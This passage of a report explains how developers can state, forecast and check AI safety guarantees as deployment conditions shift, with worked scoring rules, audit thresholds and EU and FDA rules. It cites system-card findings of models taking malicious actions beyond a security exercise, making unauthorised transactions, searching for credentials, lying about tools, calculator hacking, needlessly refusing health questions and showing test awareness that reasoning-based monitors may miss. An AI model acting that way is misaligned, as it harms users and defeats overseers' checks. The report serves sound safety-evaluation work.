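misled us add up to at most 11%, if our forecasts are well calibrated and the other assumptions hold. We recommend running six more tests of account actions before general release, because passing them all would raise the limit on their share from 1% to 2%.

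The report is under 400 words, but a reader who disagrees with the forecast can use the guarantee. For example, someone who expects account actions to reach 2% can see that the tests support a limit of only 10 per 1,000.

It also raises the decision of whether to run six tests, which reporting only the 94% would have hidden. Modest doubts about unknown requests or growing use lower the chance to about a third or a half, and six tests would make it depend much less on those assumptions. With 12 tests and 0.15% of requests of an unknown type, the breakdown value is 1.4%, and the chance of staying below it is over 99%.

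### Whether the probability should appear

Some researchers would leave the 94% out. Masten and Poirier's method centres on the weakest sufficient assumption and needs no probability. The argument for omitting the probability is that a number like 94% looks as solid as the test results, even though a different view of later users can lower it to 48%. People may also quote the number without its conditions. A developer who wants to release can lean towards a favourable estimate, whereas anyone with the test results can check the breakdown value.

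Sometimes the data offer almost no basis for a probability. Owusu and Avila Márquez discuss an Italian study of whether temporary-agency jobs lead to permanent ones. People who took such jobs were concentrated in certain areas, but analysts can't tell from the data whether they influenced each other or lived in similar places. In simulations based on the study, the resulting error ranged from zero to 0.158, compared with a true effect of 0.18. An analyst who put a 90% probability on the second, harmless explanation would be adding an opinion that readers could mistake for a finding.

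The case for including a probability is that readers will otherwise supply their own. A release committee can't act on a curve alone. If it approves the preview, it has in effect judged the chance that account actions will exceed 1% to be acceptably low. The developer's analysts have seen the drift record, the launch plan and the rollout counts, so their estimate is likely to be better than one a committee member makes during the meeting.

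The history of cut-offs supports this argument. Neither the s-value nor delta comes with a probability, and people have used rules of thumb instead. Gupta and Rothenhäusler offered 0.6 for the s-value because they expected some users to want a threshold, and economists settled on 1 for delta. Each rule contains a judgement about how much shift is plausible, but that judgement is harder to see and challenge than a stated probability. Diegert and colleagues showed that the rule for delta can be wrong, but only after it had spread through the leading journals.

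Their result also gives the other side some support, because it shows how readily researchers adopt a convenient number without checking what it means. People could do the same with a probability in a safety report.

The argument for including the probability is stronger for a release decision, as long as the report also gives the probability's source and main alternatives. The committee has to act on some estimate, and a stated one can be checked later. The curve and the breakdown value are more useful when a developer publishes a guarantee for customers whose use it can't predict. A hospital and a software company will have different shares of account actions, and each knows more about its own plans than the developer does.

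When the evidence is very weak, the developer can give a range, such as "between 50% and 95%, depending on how later users behave". If even a range would be arbitrary, the developer should say that it has no basis for an estimate. A committee that knows this could wait for more evidence or pay for more tests.

### How recent safety reports word their assumptions

Developers usually acknowledge in their safety reports that tests differ from real use, but they seldom say by how much. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that error rates on its difficult prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". In another test, Astra never attacked infrastructure outside its assigned task, and OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish how the model would behave in real settings. OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limits six days after publishing the card. These warnings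 are accurate, but readers can't tell from them whether real failure rates might be twice or a hundred times as high as the measured ones.

Some results in the same card come closer to a curve, because they show what happens when one condition changes. In simulated workplaces, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction, in 3.4% of cases without instructions on when to ask for confirmation and in 3.0% with them. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 18.8% and 8.0%. A business that deploys the model without those instructions can therefore see roughly how much more often to expect such outcomes.

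The card also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the effect was larger. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Users often leave such limits unstated, so a report that gave only the second result would omit a breakdown condition.

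In its reports, Anthropic rates risk in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, for the August 2026 risk report Anthropic expressed each kind of risk as a product of three terms and rated most of the terms with phrases such as "low" or "somewhat low".

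Words like these are hard to multiply. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1% and another 10%, the product of three low terms is one in a million for the first reader and one in a thousand for the second. The August report also relied on several assumptions about deployment. Anthropic argued that a model was highly unlikely to misbehave in use without showing similar behaviour in training, that external use carried less risk than internal use, and that its eight routes to catastrophe covered the important possibilities. Numerical estimates for these assumptions would be rough, but readers could see which assumptions mattered most.

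A condition can also fail without anyone forecasting it, because people assume it already holds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anyone making a claim that depends on a safeguard should therefore state when someone last checked that the safeguard was working, and on which traffic.

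### Rewriting a real claim

OpenAI's replay of coding tasks is a good candidate for the recommended form because the card gives the counts. As described earlier, a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of 54,218 tasks from inside the company. Suppose a customer could tolerate severe flags in 0.2% of tasks. The claim could then read:

> A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 0.063% of replayed internal tasks. With 95% confidence, the rate for such tasks is below 0.084%. Outside use will contain a different mix of tasks. If each kind of task keeps its own rate and none becomes more than twice as common, the overall rate will stay below 0.17%. If some become five times as common, it could reach 0.42%. The rate stays within our 0.2% tolerance as long as no kind of task becomes more than 2.4 times as common. For comparison, a change in ChatGPT conversations over a few months altered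 the rate of one misbehaviour about 2.5-fold in replay. We estimate a ___% chance that no kind of task is more than 2.4 times as common outside the company, based on ___. The replayed tasks exclude kinds of task that our staff never request, tasks without tool calls, and tasks whose files we couldn't recover, and another model simulated the tools. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, so it may miss misbehaviour that the reasoning doesn't reveal. In 9.6% of tasks, that reasoning showed awareness of being tested.

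Only OpenAI can fill in the blanks, because outsiders can't compare its internal and external traffic. ChatGPT's history suggests that the chance may not be high, since a change of about that size occurred within that one product in a few months, and staff and customers probably differ more than that. But the 2.4 assumes the worst case, in which all the flagged tasks belong to the kinds that grow, so a larger change wouldn't necessarily take the rate above 0.2%.

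Rates for each kind of task would make the claim more precise. Astra received fewer severe flags than its predecessor overall, but more flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A customer whose tasks often involve credentials could therefore see less improvement than the average, or none.

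## Checking the forecast after release

In the thirteenth week after release, the assistant's developer can count how many requests are account actions and compare the result with its forecast. The comparison is fair only if nobody can change its terms after seeing the data, so the developer should set them in a dated document before release.

| Term | Entry for the preview |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Account actions as a share of all requests |
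| Window | The thirteenth week after release |
| Measurement | The current classifier, run on 10,000 requests drawn at random |
| Forecast | A median of 0.67%, a 95th percentile of 1.03% and a 94% chance of staying below 1% |
| Naive forecast | 0.7%, the same share as in the rollout |
| Scoring rules | The three rules described below |

Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concludes from replayed conversations that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues later found that the rate of lying about tools had roughly tripled and that extremist content had risen more than fivefold from a very low base. The card doesn't define "very significant", so readers can't tell whether the prediction failed. Its forecasts of individual rates are easier to check, such as the forecast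 of about 47 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies, where the measured rate was 63.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a numerical score. In the rules below, lower scores are better. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

Some obvious scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty for a stated probability is its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 94% chance would expect a penalty of 0.11 for saying 94% but only 0.06 for saying 100%, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is proper. The expected penalty is then 0.056 for saying 94% and 0.060 for saying 100%.

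For a forecast of a rate, the developer can use the binomial log score:

−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of sampled requests and K is the number that turn out to be account actions. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. A forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens even once. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues calculate forecast rates from past counts as (K + ½)/(N + 1). If a rollout of 2,000 requests contained no account actions, the forecast would be 0.025%.

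To score a forecast of the 95th percentile, the developer multiplies the distance between the forecast and the outcome by 0.95 if the outcome is higher than the forecast and by 0.05 if it is lower. Guessing too low is therefore penalized 19 times as much per unit as guessing too high, the same ratio that led to the 95th percentile in the earlier cost calculation.

Suppose a colleague expects account actions to grow by half as people get used to them. The colleague forecasts a median share of 1%, a 95th percentile of 1.54% and a 48% chance of staying below 1%. In the thirteenth week, 90 of the 10,000 sampled requests, or 0.9%, are account actions.

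| Score (lower is better) | Developer | Colleague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binomial log score for the median | 517.1 | 514.1 |
| Brier score for the chance of staying below 1% | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| Quantile score for the 95th percentile, in points | 0.0065 | 0.032 |

The colleague did better on the rate. The difference of about 3 in the log score means the observed count was about 20 times as probable under the colleague's median as under the developer's. The naive forecast, at 516.2, also beat the developer's. But the developer did better on the other two scores, including the one for the 1% limit that the guarantee depends on. Without a main score chosen in advance, each could claim to have won.

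One week's result provides little evidence of whether the developer's probabilities are reliable, so checking them takes many forecasts. If the developer gives a 94% chance on 20 separate occasions, it should expect about one miss. If the forecasts were well calibrated, four or more misses would happen only about 3% of the time.

### OpenAI's preregistered forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 in a public registry. They fixed a window from 7 to 21 days after release and a grading instruction for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their main hypothesis was that replay would get a lower average binomial log score than the naive forecast. A second hypothesis compared replay with OpenAI's difficult prompts in nine categories.

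The first version, filed on 6 March 2026, is described as a pre-release filing, although the system card is dated 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the measurement window had not opened when the version was filed.

After release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. It left the categories, window, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests unchanged. The window had closed by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

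When they looked, they found two mistakes, both of which had favoured replay. One had made the forecasts from the difficult prompts less accurate than they should have been. The other was a transcription error in the naive forecast, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricating facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268.

| Version | p-value against the naive forecast | p-value against the difficult prompts |
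| --- | --- | --- |
| Filed on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If replay and its rival were equally good, the difference between their scores in each category would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test reverses the signs of these differences in every possible combination, and the p-value is the share of combinations in which the average favours replay at least as much as the observed average. A p-value of 0.66 gives no support to the claim that replay is better than the naive forecast, but it doesn't show that replay is worse.

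The published rates show that the single transcription error accounts for the whole change in the average score between the April and final versions. A developer should therefore check the naive forecast as carefully as its own before freezing either, and should preferably have software copy the figures.

Fabricating facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking, three of the twenty categories, account for 81% of the total absolute difference in score. Leaving out fabricated facts alone would shift the average to favour replay.

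This happens because the log score gives more weight to common behaviours. The penalty for forecasting half the true rate is about 100 times as large for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 3 times. Williams and colleagues say they care more about multiplicative errors, but chose the log score for the formal tests because it matches how the counts arise. A developer that worries most about rare, severe failures could weight each category by its harm per failure, as long as it fixes the weights in advance.

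The April forecasts show what the improved simulation could have predicted, but OpenAI had only the March ones when it released the model. The improvement didn't help in every category. The harassment forecast fell from 47 per 100,000 in the system card to 37, further from the measured rate of 63. A developer that revises a forecast should keep and score every version.

Forecasters should also label any corrections they make after seeing the outcomes. The p-value for the final comparison with the difficult prompts is just below the customary threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that nobody should call the result confirmatory.

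A frozen forecast is of little use if the measurement procedure changes. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because its simulation pipeline had changed significantly. It says it will prioritise such checks in future. Running the old pipeline alongside the new one for one more release would probably have made a fair check possible.

### What an audit can rule out

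Scores cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the developer listed in advance. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind would occur above a detection threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 replies. The threshold comes from four steps:

1. Assume that the audit recognises any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample.
2. Assume that there are at most 10 new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing any of them to 5%, allow a 0.5% chance for each.
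3. Find how common a behaviour must be to have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The answer is a rate at which the sample would contain about 20 cases on average.
4. Divide 20 by the sample size of about 700,000.

The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's conversations, which supports the prediction if the two assumptions hold. The first assumption is more doubtful because the main evidence for it, the calculator-hacking result described earlier, concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. If auditors needed to see a behaviour 50 times before recognising it, the threshold would rise to about 10 per 100,000. A developer could test its audit by planting ten examples of each of several invented misbehaviours in the sample and counting how many kinds the auditors find.

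Smaller samples give much weaker results. By the same calculation, a company that audits 20,000 conversations can rule out only behaviours that occur more than once in 1,000.

### Finding the cause of a miss

A guarantee can fail because conditions changed more than forecast or because the system was more sensitive than it appeared in tests. It can also appear to fail because the developer measured live use differently from the tests. The developer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

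In the first example, the assistant failed on 1.7% of test requests, and the developer claimed a failure rate below 2%. Suppose graders now find that 2.47% of live requests fail:

| Calculation | Failure rate | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test answers with the original grading | 1.70% | |
| The same answers, graded as in live use | 1.90% | 0.20 points |
| The same, reweighted to the live usage profile | 2.17% | 0.27 points |
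| Live use | 2.47% | 0.30 points |

The first increase comes from how failures are measured. The live graders also count needless refusals of health questions, which raises the failure rate for that class in the tests from 5% to 7.5%. The second comes from a change in conditions, because 3 percentage points of traffic have moved from writing to account actions. The third comes from account actions failing 16% of the time in live use instead of 10%.

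The last two amounts depend on the order of the steps. If the developer changes the failure rate before the usage profile, the higher failure rate adds only 0.12 points and the new profile adds 0.45. The report should give both versions, or at least state the order.

With the original grading, the live rate would be 2.27%, so the claim did fail. It failed because account actions went wrong more often than in testing, which broke one of the claim's conditions. The developer would be wrong to blame its forecast of the usage profile, because the profile moved by only 3 points, less than the breakdown value of 3.3. If each class had kept its failure rate from testing, the overall rate would have been 1.97%.

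If the system fails more often after release than forecast, the developer can look for the cause by running the old test requests through the live system again. If more of them fail than before, the system, its tools or the correct answers have changed. Otherwise, live requests are probably harder than the test requests, or the original test result was lucky.

A fault in the records can also look like a change in users, as in the music-streaming example. Leest and colleagues look for direct signs of a fault, such as a marker showing that a data join failed. They then reproduce the fault on older data with known outcomes to see how much it affects the model. A real change in users may call for retraining, while a broken data pipeline needs repair.

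Different measurements can disagree without either being wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's safety report, describes a test in which the share of unacceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% for an earlier model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so both results could be right. OpenAI says it will investigate the difference.

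Developers have a stronger motive to look for measurement errors when a result is bad. They should run the same checks when a forecast succeeds, since both mistakes in the GPT-5.4 analysis made OpenAI's method look better.

### When to restate or withdraw a guarantee

If conditions move beyond the assumed shift, the conditional guarantee no longer applies, though it was not false. The developer should restate it for the new conditions, add the shift to its record of past drift, and widen future forecasts if its forecasts miss too often. For example, if account actions in the preview reached 1.4% of use, the claim of at most 5 serious failures per 1,000 requests would no longer apply, even if nobody had seen a failure. The six original tests would then support a limit of 7 per 1,000.

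If the system fails too often while conditions stay within the assumed shift, the guarantee is wrong. The developer should withdraw it and test again before making a new one. If the measuring procedure has changed, the developer should recalculate the test and live results with the same procedure before deciding what to do.

The developer can set the cut-offs in advance. Suppose account actions stay below 1% and graders check a random sample of 2,000 live requests:

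| Serious failures in the sample | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Keep the claim, which this sample supports with 95% confidence |
| 5 to 15 | Suspend the claim and check more requests |
| 16 or more | Withdraw the claim, because so many failures would be unlikely if it were true |

These cut-offs apply to a single check. A developer that checks every week needs a sequential test like the one for the staged rollout.

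### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to follow a documented monitoring plan after release. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, providers must actively collect performance data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, lists shorter deadlines of 10 days when someone has died and 2 days for widespread or severe incidents.

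In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, notes that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 also stayed the same. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats both articles as applying from that date to AI in many of the products covered by other EU safety laws. The articles' practical effect before December 2027 is unclear because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed.

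Unless public authorities use them, high-risk systems already in use before the postponed dates will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A large shift in deployment conditions alone would not bring them under the rules.

The July amendment also requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The law firm Steptoe points out that this guidance replaces a planned binding template, though providers must still have a plan.

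In the United States, the FDA handles changes to AI medical devices partly through predetermined change control plans. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A manufacturer with a plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding.

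The EU duties cover what happens in use, and the FDA's plans cover changes that the manufacturer makes to its own device. Neither EU article requires a forecast of deployment shift, and none of the three parts of an FDA plan is a forecast of this kind. A developer could include one in its EU monitoring plan, with the expected usage profile, the breakdown value and the result that would lead it to withdraw the guarantee. The performance data it already has to collect would then also show whether the guarantee still applies.
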